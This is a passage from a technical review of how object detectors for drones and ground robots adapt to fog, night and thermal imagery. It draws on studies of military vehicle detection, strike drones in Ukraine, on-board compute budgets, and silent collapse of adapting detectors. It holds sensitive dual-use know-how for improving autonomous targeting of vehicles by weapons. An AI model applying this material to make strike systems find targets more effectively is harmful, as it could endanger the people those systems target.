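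The label counts are too low because Prabhakar and colleagues used a separate set of labelled target images to choose the best version of the detector in every few-shot and adaptation run. A user with only five labelled tiles would have none left for this choice. Adaptation also had this advantage over the source-only model, which the team chose using source images, but still did worse on soybean.

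Drawing boxes on 400 images would take about 33 hours at an assumed five minutes per image, though the time would vary with the number of objects. An armed force may find it harder to collect 400 suitable night images of the right vehicles than to label them. But it needs some labelled images from the target conditions in any case, to measure whether adaptation has helped.

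## Do results from road scenes hold for drone views and military imagery?

The general lessons from driving data probably hold for drone images, but the size of the gains does not. Adaptation has nearly doubled detection scores on aerial images with rendered haze, but its benefit in real haze is still unclear. Thermal cameras do not need light at night, but their images change as surfaces heat and cool. Few public tests cover military vehicles, and those that do don't measure adaptation to weather or darkness.

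### What changes when the camera is in the air

Drones film vehicles from farther away than dashboard cameras do, and the distance can vary greatly within one frame. The table is for a car 4.5 metres long in fog with a visibility of 600 metres. It assumes the drone flies at a height of 100 metres and its camera has a 60-degree field of view 1,920 pixels wide.

| Angle below the horizon | Distance | Length of the car | After shrinking the image to 640 pixels | Light that reaches the camera |
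|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° (straight down) | 100 m | 75 pixels | 25 pixels | 61% |
| 30° | 200 m | 37 pixels | 12 pixels | 37% |
| 10° | 576 m | 13 pixels | 4 pixels | 6% |

A single tilted frame can include both of the last two rows, so the smallest cars are also the most faded. Many detectors first shrink images to about 640 pixels, which leaves the distant car only four pixels long.

Longer exposures at night add motion blur. If the drone turns at 30 degrees a second during an exposure of 1/30 of a second, each object smears across about 29 pixels, more than twice the length of the distant car. With a daytime exposure of 1/1000 of a second, the smear is less than one pixel.

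Altitude affects which parts of an object are visible as well as how large it appears. A detector that has learned to recognise vehicles by their roofs from high up has to recognise their sides at low altitude. SF-TMAT, the teacher-student method that Chen and colleagues designed for drone images, performed much worse on images from very low altitude because its training set contained few of them.

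### HazyDet and the value of distance

*HazyDet* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the main public test of object detection from drones in fog. It has about 11,600 images with 383,000 labelled cars, trucks and buses. Only 600 of the images (5 per cent) show real haze. The rest are clear drone photographs with haze added by the formula used for Foggy Cityscapes, based on distances estimated by a neural network. More than 60 per cent of the objects in the main training set each cover less than a thousandth of the image.

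The rendered haze is hard to relate to real visibility. Its density centres on an attenuation coefficient (β) of 0.045 per metre, or a visibility of about 67 metres. In such haze, a drone looking straight down from 100 metres would receive about 1 per cent of the light from the ground. Detectors still perform well on these images, so either the drones flew low or the network underestimated the distances.

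Real haze proved much harder than rendered haze. The table shows results for Faster R-CNN, apparently on the stricter range of overlaps.

| Training or treatment | Rendered haze | Real haze |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear drone images | 39.5 | 21.5 |
| Same detector, with the best of nine dehazers | 44.8 | 24.2 |
| Trained on labelled hazy images | 48.7 | 33.4 |

The last detector was trained first on rendered haze and then, for the test on real haze, on 400 labelled images of real haze. In rendered haze, dehazing achieved 58 per cent of the gain that labelled training did, but in real haze it achieved only 23 per cent, and three of the nine dehazers lowered the score. Some of the gain from the 400 images may come from the detector learning the places and cameras in the real set, which also supplied the test images.

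Feng and colleagues also built DeCoDet, a detector that estimates the distance at each position in the image and uses the estimate to generate the filters for that position. It can therefore process a small, faded shape far away differently from a large, sharp one nearby. They started with a detector called VFNet, which scored 25.6 on real haze after training only on rendered haze. Further training on the 400 real images raised the score to 35.6. Estimating distances added 0.2 points, and using them to generate filters added another 1.1. A training loss that tolerates errors in the estimated distances brought the score to 38.0.

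Distance added 2.4 points and increased computation by a quarter, while 400 labelled images added ten points. The smaller gain is also less certain because the real test set has only 200 images, with 142 trucks and 179 buses.

### A teacher and student for hazy drone images

SF-TMAT adapts a detector to hazy images without labels for them. It starts from Deformable DETR and changes two parts of the usual teacher-student loop. One is masking, which hides part of the student's feature maps and trains the student to reconstruct them. If the current loss is below its recent average, the method hides one or two percentage points more of the maps; otherwise it hides less.

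The other change is the pseudo-label threshold N, which each class sets for itself:

$$N \leftarrow \gamma N + (1-\gamma)\,(0.5\sqrt{m} - 0.2\,v)$$

Here, m and v are the mean and variance of the class's confidence scores, and γ controls how slowly the threshold changes. Fixed limits keep N within a set range. If cars have a mean score of 0.64 and trucks 0.25, both with a variance of 0.04, their thresholds move towards 0.39 and 0.24. A truck detection can therefore be used as a label at a score that would be too low for a car. The variance has only a small effect, although the method calls this step "variance feedback". Scores between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, so the variance term can lower the value in brackets by at most 0.05.

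Chen and colleagues adapted the detector from HazyDet's clear images to its images with rendered haze. They then tested it, without further training, on the 600 images of real haze and on visible-light images from DroneVehicle, most of them taken at night. SFA, O2net, MRT and RST are earlier adaptation methods. The scores are AP50 or mAP50.

| Method | Rendered haze, mean | Car | Truck | Bus | Real haze, mean | DroneVehicle, mean |
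|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 34.6 | 48.8 | 13.6 | 41.4 | – | – |
| SFA | 65.8 | 82.5 | 42.2 | 72.8 | 36.6 | 39.1 |
| O2net | 64.0 | 75.6 | 43.3 | 73.2 | 36.9 | 44.1 |
| MRT | 64.2 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 77.3 | 35.5 | 43.8 |
| RST | 64.6 | 82.1 | 41.3 | 70.4 | 37.3 | 42.9 |
| SF-TMAT | 66.9 | 77.9 | 44.9 | 78.1 | 37.7 | 44.8 |

SF-TMAT gained 32.3 points in rendered haze, mostly from training across both domains with masking rather than from its new parts. That training alone reached 59.5, before any teacher was involved, and the complete method reached 66.9. The score fell to 63.5 when the share of masking was fixed and to 65.4 when the thresholds were fixed, so adjusting them added 3.4 and 1.5 points. As with Foggy Cityscapes, having labelled clear versions of the hazy images also made adaptation easier.

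The gain in real haze and at night is unknown because the team did not test the source-only model there. The ranking of methods changed with the conditions, and SFA came second in rendered haze but last on the mostly night-time images.

SF-TMAT probably does not beat training with labels, although its developers claim it does. They compare its score of 66.9 with 48.7 for Faster R-CNN trained on labelled haze, but the 48.7 comes from *HazyDet* and was apparently measured on the stricter range of overlaps. On that range, SF-TMAT scored 38.1. Deformable DETR, the detector SF-TMAT is built on, scored 51.5 in *HazyDet* after training on labelled haze, so adaptation seems to have fallen about 13 points short of training with labels.

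Darkness remains a large problem in drone images even after adaptation. *FlyAwareV2* (2025) adapted segmentation networks from synthetic to real images. The networks' scores, which measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, ranged from 49.7 to 54.2 per cent by day and from 23.4 to 29.1 per cent at night.

### From colour photographs to thermal images

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that objects emit, so they work without visible light. But labelled thermal data is scarce, and detectors trained on colour photographs perform poorly on thermal images. In *Unlocking Thermal Aerial Imaging* (2025), a detector trained on visible-light images of drones scored 0.429 mAP50 on thermal ones, while a detector trained on synthetic thermal images scored 0.995.

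One remedy is to convert labelled colour photographs into thermal images. This is harder than turning daytime photographs into night ones because a photograph does not show how warm things are. Two parked trucks of the same model look alike in colour even if one engine has just stopped and the other has been cold for days.

Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research institute that works on defence, tested the idea on civilian vehicles seen from drones in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026). They trained several translators on paired colour and thermal images from three datasets. They then used the translators to convert labelled colour images from two other datasets, Kust4K and VTUAV, and added the results to the thermal training images of an RF-DETR detector. Kust4K resembles the training data, while VTUAV was filmed by drones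 flying at 5 to 20 metres. The scores are mAP on the stricter range of overlaps, averaged over three runs.

| Images added to training | Kust4K | VTUAV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| Colour photographs | 57.1 | 30.1 |
| The same photographs in greyscale | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| Translated by Stable Diffusion 3.5, three versions of each | 60.1 | 38.4 |
| Greyscale plus one translated version | 62.4 | 40.2 |
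| Translated by FLUX-LoRA | 46.3 | 21.1 |
| Real thermal images | 67.5 | 52.3 |

Training on greyscale images closed half of the gap to real thermal training on Kust4K and 30 per cent on VTUAV. Eker and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes from showing the detector the new places, viewpoints and vehicle sizes. On Kust4K, three of the four image translators did worse than greyscale, although Eker and colleagues state in their abstract that synthetic thermal images consistently beat it. FLUX-LoRA even harmed detection, because it sometimes moved vehicles while their boxes stayed in place.

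This method needs labelled colour photographs of the target area taken in usable light. The team discarded image pairs it could not align, most often because the colour image was too dark. The results therefore show how to reuse a daytime archive for a thermal detector, but are weaker evidence about night operations.

Other methods need no labels from the target area, but most tests use road scenes. *SS-DC* (2025), for example, adapts from 5,663 labelled colour images to 4,856 unlabelled thermal ones, all from a driver-assistance dataset. According to the survey *Deep learning based infrared small object segmentation* (2025), most research on infrared adaptation covers short distances.

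### Thermal images have their own day and night

Suppose a parked truck's steel reaches 45°C at noon and the ground 38°C. In a thermal image, the truck then appears as a bright shape on a darker background. By midnight the thin steel may have cooled to 8°C while the ground is still at 14°C, so the truck now appears darker than the ground. In the evening there is a point, called thermal crossover, when both have the same temperature and the truck almost disappears from the image. A hot engine would remain visible, but a detector trained on noon images has learned to find a whole bright vehicle.

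Eker and colleagues randomly inverted thermal images during training, so that hot objects appeared bright in some and dark in others. This helps with cameras that use different display modes, but it only partly imitates nightfall. Inversion reverses every contrast in the image, while nightfall reverses the contrast of a cold truck but not that of a person or a running engine.

Two studies suggest that these changes affect detection. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) found that even the best detector missed over 40 per cent of drones, with more misses during thermal crossover, against cluttered city backgrounds and for very small targets. In *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion*, Gallagher, Oughton and Košecká (2025) flew a drone with colour and thermal cameras over inert landmines from the US Army. The ground averaged about 0°C in January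 and 30°C in May. Detectors trained on images from both months did 1.8 to 9.6 per cent better than those trained on images from one. All flights took place between sunrise and sunset, so the study did not measure the effect of moving from day to night.

Low resolution is another drawback of thermal cameras. The Kurbas 256, a Ukrainian thermal camera for small strike drones, has 256 by 192 pixels, according to Fakty's *Используют ли тепловизоры на FPV-дронах* (2026). With an assumed 40-degree lens, a vehicle five metres long would cover about 3.5 pixels at 500 metres. Fakty also reports that thermal cameras can find vehicles in dense fog, but gives no measurement. Fog droplets scatter and absorb thermal radiation too, so the benefit depends on droplet size and distance.

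### What public tests on military vehicles measure

*Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) notes that military image sets are often small and sensitive. STORE, a European Defence Fund project, provides a rare look at a non-public set. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested public detectors on 3,316 frames showing people, civilian vehicles and military vehicles such as T-72 tanks. None of the detectors had been trained on the project's military images.

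The best detector, a large RT-DETR, scored only 29.3 AP50. For small objects seen from the air, no detector exceeded 10 per cent when scored over the stricter range of overlap thresholds. Some of the errors would matter little in practice. For example, a box that leaves out a tank's gun barrel may count as wrong even though the detector found the tank. The test was easier than target recognition because it counted tanks, trucks and cars all as "vehicle".

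Viewpoint had a clear effect. Further training on VisDrone, a set of civilian drone images from China, raised a medium-sized RT-DETR's score from 17.5 to 27.1 on the aerial frames but lowered it from 26.9 to 18.9 on the ground-level ones. The effect of weather cannot be isolated because all the aerial frames come from a French site with some rain and all the ground-level ones come from a snowy site in Norway. The study also does not report results for day and night separately.

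Researchers could use a US Army dataset to test whether night results from road scenes hold for military imagery. It contains thermal and visible videos of military and civilian vehicles in a desert, filmed by day and at night at distances of 1 to 5 kilometres. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on thermal images of four of these vehicles at distances up to 2.5 kilometres. It scored 99.6 mAP50 on other frames from the same distances but 37.7 at 3 kilometres, where a vehicle appears only a sixth smaller than at 2.5. The first score is probably so high because the test frames closely resembled the training frames, since both came from one-minute videos at 30 frames a second. The team pooled day and night, so the score for each is unknown.

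A search of published work found no study that trains a detector on such daytime recordings and measures its adaptation at night, and none that adapts a detector of military vehicles to real bad weather. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) comes close, since its test images include military vehicles, but its rain is simulated.

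### Reports from the war in Ukraine

Drones with machine vision are in use in Ukraine, but many of them have an easier task than the detectors above. An analyst in Ukraine's 413th regiment of unmanned systems told Business Insider that many of the country's drones use "target lock", according to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*. A human operator chooses the target, and the drone keeps following it if jamming or a steep dive cuts the connection. The software has to track one marked object for a short time, but does not have to find it first among trees, wrecks and civilian cars.

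Ukrainian intelligence has described Russian drones and cruise missiles that can search for and select targets on their own, according to AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects that operators will still be needed in the medium term, because an error on a long flight could endanger civilians or the drone's own side.

Claims about how drones perform in darkness and fog come mainly from manufacturers. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, presents its Lupynis drone as a night weapon with a thermal camera and autonomous guidance (24 Канал, *Работает ночью и в условиях РЭБ*). Ukrspecsystems has added image-processing modes for fog, haze and dusk to reconnaissance drone cameras, according to Večernji list's *Pogledajte novo modernizirano oružje Ukrajine*. *Ukraine's Bulava drone can now hunt in the dark* (Vivdych, 2026)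 reports that the Bulava strike drone now has one camera for day and night, a range of 130 kilometres and a flight time of 110 minutes, but these figures do not measure how well it recognises targets.

The search found no measured recognition rate at night or in fog from either side. A hit rate is not a substitute, because it also depends on the operator's choice of target, jamming, the pilot's skill and the warhead.

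### Which findings are likely to carry over

Findings that follow from how training works are the most likely to transfer. Misplaced boxes in translated images will harm a howitzer detector as much as a car detector. Labelled images from the target conditions should also remain the most effective remedy, since they brought large gains in both real haze and thermal images. Tests on rendered fog will probably overstate the gains from adaptation methods in aerial images as well.

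Settings and rankings are less likely to transfer. A confidence threshold tuned on large cars may discard most vehicles that are four pixels long. Correcting batch normalisation for the whole frame is also riskier in the tilted view above, where the light that reaches the camera falls from 37 to 6 per cent. HazyDet's main training images contain 33 objects on average and the STORE frames about three, so the same update rule would have far fewer pseudo-labels per image on the military set.

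Of the results from road scenes, those at night are the weakest guide to military imagery, because a detector can learn to rely on cars' headlamps and tail lights. A military vehicle trying to stay hidden drives without lights and may be under camouflage netting. It is also more likely to be filmed with a thermal camera, which picks up little of the signal from lamps that a road detector has learned.

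## Can a drone or ground robot adapt on its own hardware?

A small drone can correct its detector's normalisation statistics in flight or switch to a stored detector for fog or night, because neither needs training. Teacher-student training fits in the memory of a current embedded board when training on one image at a time, but it is probably too slow to help during a short flight. A ground robot has more time because it can train while parked. Nearly all the evidence on embedded boards comes from classifiers. A search found no published measurement of the memory, speed and power of a detector adapting on such a board.

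### Why learning costs more than detecting

During detection, each layer processes its input and passes on the result, and the computer can then reuse the memory. Training needs the input again. If a layer has input f, weights W and output fW, the gradient for its weights is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = f^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial (fW)}$$

so the computer has to store f until the backward pass reaches that layer. These stored values, called activations, take far more memory than the weights. In 32-bit numbers, 64 channels of 320 by 320 positions take 26 MB, while a 3-by-3 convolution that turns them into 64 new channels has only 0.15 MB of weights. Song, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *EcoTTA*, point out that training only the normalisation layers therefore saves much less memory than their few weights suggest.

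Self-training adds a second copy of the detector and more passes. For each image, FogTTA runs the teacher twice and the student once, then a backward pass that takes roughly as long as two forward ones, for a total of about five times the computation of detection alone. Abedi and colleagues describe FogTTA as real-time, but they ran it on a desktop graphics card and report no figures for latency, memory use or power.

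Many embedded accelerators can't train a detector because they only run inference, with weights rounded to 8 bits. If the weights range from −1 to 1, the 256 possible values are about 0.008 apart, so rounding would erase an update of 0.0001. Training needs a more precise copy of the weights and a processor that can run the backward pass.

### A budget for one small detector

YOLOX-S is a small detector with 8.94 million weights, according to *Visual Detector Compression via Location-Aware Discriminant Analysis* (2025). The Jetson Orin Nano Super, an embedded board from Nvidia, has about 7.8 GB of usable memory, which its processor and graphics unit share. The table shows the estimated memory needed to train YOLOX-S on this board with a teacher and a student.

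| Memory for | One image at a time | Batch of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher and student weights | 0.07 GB | 0.07 GB |
| Gradients and the optimiser's running averages | 0.11 GB | 0.11 GB |
| Stored activations | 0.7 GB | 10.6 GB |
| Software (assumed) | 0.2 GB | 0.2 GB |
| Total | about 1 GB | about 11 GB |

The activation figures come from *EmbodiTTA* (Ma, Kwon and Ma, 2025), which adapted a ResNet-50 classifier on a similar Jetson board. Each extra image in the batch took about 81 MB, or 0.7 GB when scaled from the usual 224 by 224 pixels to 640 by 640. This is probably an overestimate for YOLOX-S, which is a lighter network. Single images therefore fit in memory, but a batch of 16, which CD-Buffer uses, may not.

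Time is a tighter limit. *Energy-Efficient Fast Object Detection on Edge Devices for IoT Systems* (2026) reports that YOLOX takes 45 to 77 milliseconds per image, apparently on a Jetson. At 45 milliseconds per image and ten frames a second, the board has about 550 milliseconds left in each second after detection. Each FogTTA update needs the equivalent of four more passes, or about 180 milliseconds, if one of the teacher's two passes also supplies the detections. The board could then make three updates a second, and the teacher would take nearly four minutes to move halfway towards its student, compared with 69 seconds at ten updates a second. At 77 milliseconds per image, it would take 15 minutes.

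Running out of memory can also stop the whole computer. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) tested adaptation methods for a transformer classifier on the Orin Nano Super. Tent used up the memory with batches of 64 images, and a second attempt with 32 reset the board. The graphics unit shares memory with the operating system, so the system failed before the program could report an error. On a drone, such a reset could interrupt navigation if the same computer handles it.

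### Cheaper ways to adapt

EcoTTA (Song, Lee and colleagues) compares the memory use and accuracy of several adaptation methods for a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial noise, blur, weather and other damage. Memory use includes only weights and stored activations.

| Method | What changes | Memory | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | 91 MB | 82.4% |
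| Recomputed statistics | Means and variances | 91 MB | 72.2% |
| Tent | Normalisation weights too | 1,486 MB | 66.2% |
| CoTTA | Every weight, with a teacher | 3,132 MB | 62.6% |
| EcoTTA, 4 modules | Small added modules | 438 MB | 64.6% |
| EcoTTA, 5 modules | Small added modules | 747 MB | 63.4% |

Recomputing the statistics achieved half of CoTTA's improvement and, by this count, used no extra memory. Tent gained another six points but needed 16 times as much memory.

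EcoTTA divides the network into four or five parts and attaches a small trainable module to each. The original layers stay frozen, so the computer can discard most of their activations. A penalty keeps each module's output close to that of the frozen layers, which limits how far errors accumulate. The developer has to train the modules briefly on the original labelled images before deployment, so a unit that receives only a finished detector could not add them this way.

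Forward-only methods avoid the backward pass. In the test on the Orin Nano Super, they all fitted in memory with batches of 64, using 1.6 to 1.75 GB. The paper's own method took 7 per cent longer than plain inference, and methods with two forward passes took about twice as long. That transformer used 6-bit numbers, so forward-only adaptation can work with low-precision models. *LeanTTA* (2025) also adapts low-precision models without a backward pass, and it is stateless, meaning that it carries over no changes from earlier inputs. TinyTTA, another method for small devices, works only with networks that have early exits, which can give an answer before the last layer (Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh, *BoTTA*, 2025).

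Another way to reduce the computation is to update less often. *What, How, and When Should Object Detectors Update* (2023) does this for detectors by choosing whether to update and which part to update. EmbodiTTA trains a classifier only after its predictions become clearly less certain. It then collects 128 or 512 images, recomputes the statistics in forward passes, and trains the normalisation weights on small batches or single images. On a Jetson Orin Nano, EmbodiTTA processed 10,000 images in 239 seconds, compared with 453 seconds for EATA-C, a method related to Tent, and used 47 per cent less energy. The published speed-up of 6.7 times is relative to MECTA, the slowest method in the comparison.

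EmbodiTTA also stores normalisation layers for different conditions and starts adapting from the set closest to the new images, because a good starting point saves time. When Ma and colleagues adapted a classifier to snow, its accuracy settled within four batches if it had previously adapted to bright images, but took more than ten if it had adapted to zoom blur.

Each stored set for ResNet-50 takes only 480 KB. YOLOX-S is small enough to store a whole detector for each condition. A 16-bit copy takes 18 MB, so separate detectors for clear days, fog, snow and night would need 72 MB. Switching also works on an accelerator that cannot train, but someone must have foreseen each condition and trained a detector for it.

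### Charging a method for its delay

Most tests wait for a method to finish learning from one batch of images before supplying the next. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2023) instead supplied images at a constant rate. A method that runs at a third of that rate learns from only every third batch, and the latest version of the model classifies the others. The error of SAR, a more elaborate relative of Tent, was 56.2 per cent in the usual test and 63.4 per cent at the constant rate. SHOT, an older and faster method that trains on pseudo-labels, stayed between 59 and 60 per cent in both tests, so it was more accurate than SAR at the constant rate.

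This test is still lenient because it assumes that a second copy of the model can run without using extra computing power. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) allows only one copy and counts a batch as wrong if that copy is too busy to process it. The score is therefore the share of batches processed multiplied by the accuracy on those batches. The table shows results on ImageNet-C with images arriving as fast as the frozen model can process them. AdaBN only recomputes the normalisation statistics, and the four methods below it use backpropagation.

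| Method | Batches processed | Accuracy on those batches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| AdaBN | 97.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 41.2% | 40.3% | 16.6% |
| ETA | 41.0% | 45.6% | 18.7% |
| CMF | 25.1% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| SAR | 20.6% | 37.6% | 7.8% |

CMF was the most accurate method for 10 of the 15 types of image damage when time was unlimited, but here it scored below the frozen model. Five of the six backpropagation methods in the full comparison scored below the frozen model. Each gave its predictions almost as quickly as the frozen model, but could not start the next batch until it had finished learning. When Sreeram and colleagues allowed four times as long per batch, the ranking was nearly the same as with unlimited time. The best method therefore depends largely on how much spare computing time is available.

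The scoring penalises skipped frames more than video detection would, because a truck in a skipped frame is usually still visible in the next one. But skipped frames can matter on a fast drone. At 15 metres a second, a drone travels 1.5 metres between processed frames if its detector handles ten frames a second, and six metres if the detector handles only a quarter of those frames.

The best available speed figure for detectors comes from CD-Buffer, which cut speed from 73 to 16 frames a second on a workstation card. If frames arrived at 73 a second, it would need more than four times the frozen detector's accuracy on the frames it processed to break even under this scoring. At ten frames a second, it could process every frame, so the delay would not lower its score.

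### The problem of one short flight

Many adaptation methods need a batch of varied images, but a drone's camera delivers one frame at a time. Ma and colleagues measured how reducing the batch to a single image affects a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet-C.

| Method | Accuracy, batch of 1 | Memory | Accuracy, batch of 16 | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 26.9% | 242 MB | 26.9% | 358 MB |
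| EATA-C | 1.0% | 506 MB | 31.9% | 1,728 MB |
| ROID | 0.4% | 698 MB | 32.5% | 2,850 MB |
| MECTA | 12.0% | 378 MB | 33.2% | 1,231 MB |
| RoTTA | 32.8% | 2,829 MB | 33.9% | 11,328 MB |
| EmbodiTTA | 33.8% | 414 MB | 37.4% | 1,632 MB |

EATA-C and ROID made the classifier almost useless when they learned from one image at a time. RoTTA and EmbodiTTA avoided this by keeping earlier images, though RoTTA needed almost seven times as much memory. SAR reached 35.1 per cent with a network that uses group normalisation, which does not depend on the batch. The failure is therefore mainly a problem for networks with batch normalisation, which many transformer detectors do not use.

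Collecting images takes time. In random sequences of image corruption, EmbodiTTA detected a change after 459 images on average, then collected 128 more, and its timings imply that adaptation adds about 26 seconds. At ten frames a second, the process would take about 84 seconds, long enough for a drone flying at 15 metres a second to travel nearly 1.3 kilometres. The drone could cross the 450-metre fog bank described earlier before EmbodiTTA detected the fog.

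Successive video frames are also nearly identical, so a detector learns less from them than from the same number of separate photographs. Even with these, Danilowski and colleagues found little benefit from small sets. SHOT, the best method, multiplied a classifier's accuracy by 1.74 after learning from 256 noisy images and by 2.74 after 8,192. If a drone saved one frame a second to get more varied views, collecting 8,192 would take 2.3 hours, longer than the Bulava's flight time of 110 minutes.

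Mixed weather makes the collected frames less useful. No method in the same study improved accuracy significantly when the images contained several types of damage, and SHOT often lowered it. A flight that starts in clear air and ends in fog would therefore produce a poor training set unless a person or program sorted the frames by weather. A narrow range of objects did less harm, and SHOT raised accuracy from 27 to 57 per cent after seeing only two of the ten classes.

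Adapting briefly and then freezing the model would save power, but accuracy can collapse. When Sreeram and colleagues allowed only one second of extra computing time, five of the six backpropagation methods fell to 0.1 per cent accuracy after freezing, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, because their new normalisation statistics came from too few batches. The sixth, a version of SHOT, had kept the original statistics and stayed at 32 per cent.

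The flight time lost to adaptation depends on how much power the aircraft uses to fly. *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) measured 12.5 watts for a larger Jetson board running a network that assesses building damage. If adaptation added 10 watts by keeping the board busy between frames, a hovering drone that draws 150 watts would lose about two minutes of a 30-minute flight. A small fixed-wing drone that cruises on 50 watts would lose 18 minutes of a 110-minute flight.

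### On board, at a forward base or at a central facility

Adapting on board needs no communications, so it works under jamming, and it can respond to unexpected weather. But nobody can test the new weights before the detector uses them. People can only set limits beforehand and examine the recordings afterwards, if the drone returns. On-board adaptation is therefore better suited to making small corrections to normalisation statistics, or switching between tested models, than to training.

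At a forward base, staff can copy a drone's recordings by cable and train on a workstation between missions. They can inspect the pseudo-labels, label some local images, compare the old and new detectors on them, and keep the old one if it does better. They can also use a network too large for the drone, such as the DINOv2 model that DSOD needs only during training.

In *Towards Unbiased Source-Free Object Detection via Vision Foundation Models*, DSOD makes 30 training passes over roughly 3,000 foggy images, then five more for distillation. Even YOLOX-S would need about 6.6 hours for all 35 passes on the embedded board, assuming each image takes as long as five 45-millisecond runs of the detector. A ground robot could do this overnight while parked and connected to mains power, but a drone could not do it in flight. The weather may also have changed by the time the new detector is ready.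 Strike drones that don't return can't bring back recordings, so reconnaissance drones would have to collect images for them, preferably with the same type of camera.

Sending 1,000 frames of 100 KB each to a base by radio takes about 13 minutes at one megabit a second. Sending back a new 18 MB detector takes about two and a half minutes, and a 480 KB set of normalisation layers takes four seconds. A base could therefore update a drone in flight over a slow link, but only while the link works.

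A central facility has to collect recordings from many bases and send updated detectors back, which may take days if secret images have to travel on physical drives. But it can combine images from many units and hire people to label them. It is also the most likely of the three to have enough images of rare vehicles to test each class usefully. It could train and test separate detectors for fog, snow and night before a mission, so that a drone only has to choose the right one in flight.

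## How can an adapting detector fail without anyone noticing?

A detector that adapts during use can lose accuracy while its confidence rises and its display looks normal. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) notes that such failures often go unnoticed because the model has no true labels to check its predictions against. In long tests, most adaptation methods have ended up less accurate than the same model without adaptation. Regularly restoring the original weights prevents much of this damage, but no single safeguard catches every failure. Most of the long tests used image classifiers, so there is less evidence for detectors.

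### Collapse to a few answers

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptation methods on much longer streams of images than earlier studies had. It defines collapse as accuracy falling below that of the same model without adaptation. Its benchmark, CCC, consists of 7.5 million photographs with artificial damage that changes gradually, for example from blur to noise. A camera recording ten frames a second would need nearly nine days to take that many.

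The table shows the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier on CCC and on an older benchmark a tenth as long. ETA is a variant of Tent that skips uncertain and repetitive images, and EATA adds a penalty to ETA for moving away from the original weights.

| Method | Shorter test | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recomputed statistics | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
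| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA came second in the shorter test but fell to about 1 per cent on the medium version of CCC. RDumb, which is ETA reset to its original weights after every 1,000 updates, did best in every column. Recomputing the normalisation statistics never did worse than the frozen model, presumably because this method carries nothing over from one batch to the next.

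A collapsed classifier assigns almost every image to a few classes. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) tracked ten classes on the hard version of CCC and found that ETA eventually stopped predicting any of them. A detector can also collapse by treating everything as background.

### Why confidence and an empty screen mislead

Entropy minimisation, as described earlier, pushes scores away from 0.5, and it does so whether or not the answer is right. A detector typically computes the score p for a class from a raw output z, which is positive if p is above 0.5 and negative if it is below. If the update could adjust z directly, one step with learning rate η would be

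$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,p(1-p)\,z$$

This rule does not use the true label. Suppose a rock scores 0.6 as a truck and a real truck in fog scores 0.4. After enough updates, the rock might score 0.9 and the truck 0.1. A display with a threshold of 0.5 would show a box around the rock and none around the truck throughout, while the rock's score rose.

If the detector instead misses every object, the screen looks the same as it would over an empty landscape. Suppose an average of three trucks an hour pass along a watched road at random times. Even a perfect detector would have a 37 per cent chance of reporting nothing in a given 20 minutes, and a 5 per cent chance of reporting nothing in a given hour. An operator who knew the usual traffic would therefore need about an hour without detections to become suspicious, and one watching an unfamiliar road could infer very little from their absence.

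### Errors that build up slowly

*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes error accumulation, in which mistakes in early updates spread to later ones and compound. A teacher that changes slowly is supposed to prevent this. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual teacher, which keeps 99.9 per cent of its weights at each update, with one that never changes. It uses two training losses, one that makes the student's predictions match the teacher's and one that compares their features. The table shows the student's accuracy in per cent on ImageNet-C and CCC.

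| Loss and teacher | ImageNet-C once | Mean over 20 repeats | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Predictions, moving teacher | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Predictions, frozen teacher | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Features, moving teacher | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Features, frozen teacher | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |

Both moving teachers worked well on the first pass, and their accuracy began to fall only after the second or third, so a test of ordinary length would have missed the decline. A moving teacher gradually absorbs the student's errors and then produces worse labels. A frozen teacher also makes mistakes, but they don't grow. The student can still surpass it by learning to make consistent predictions on altered versions of each image.

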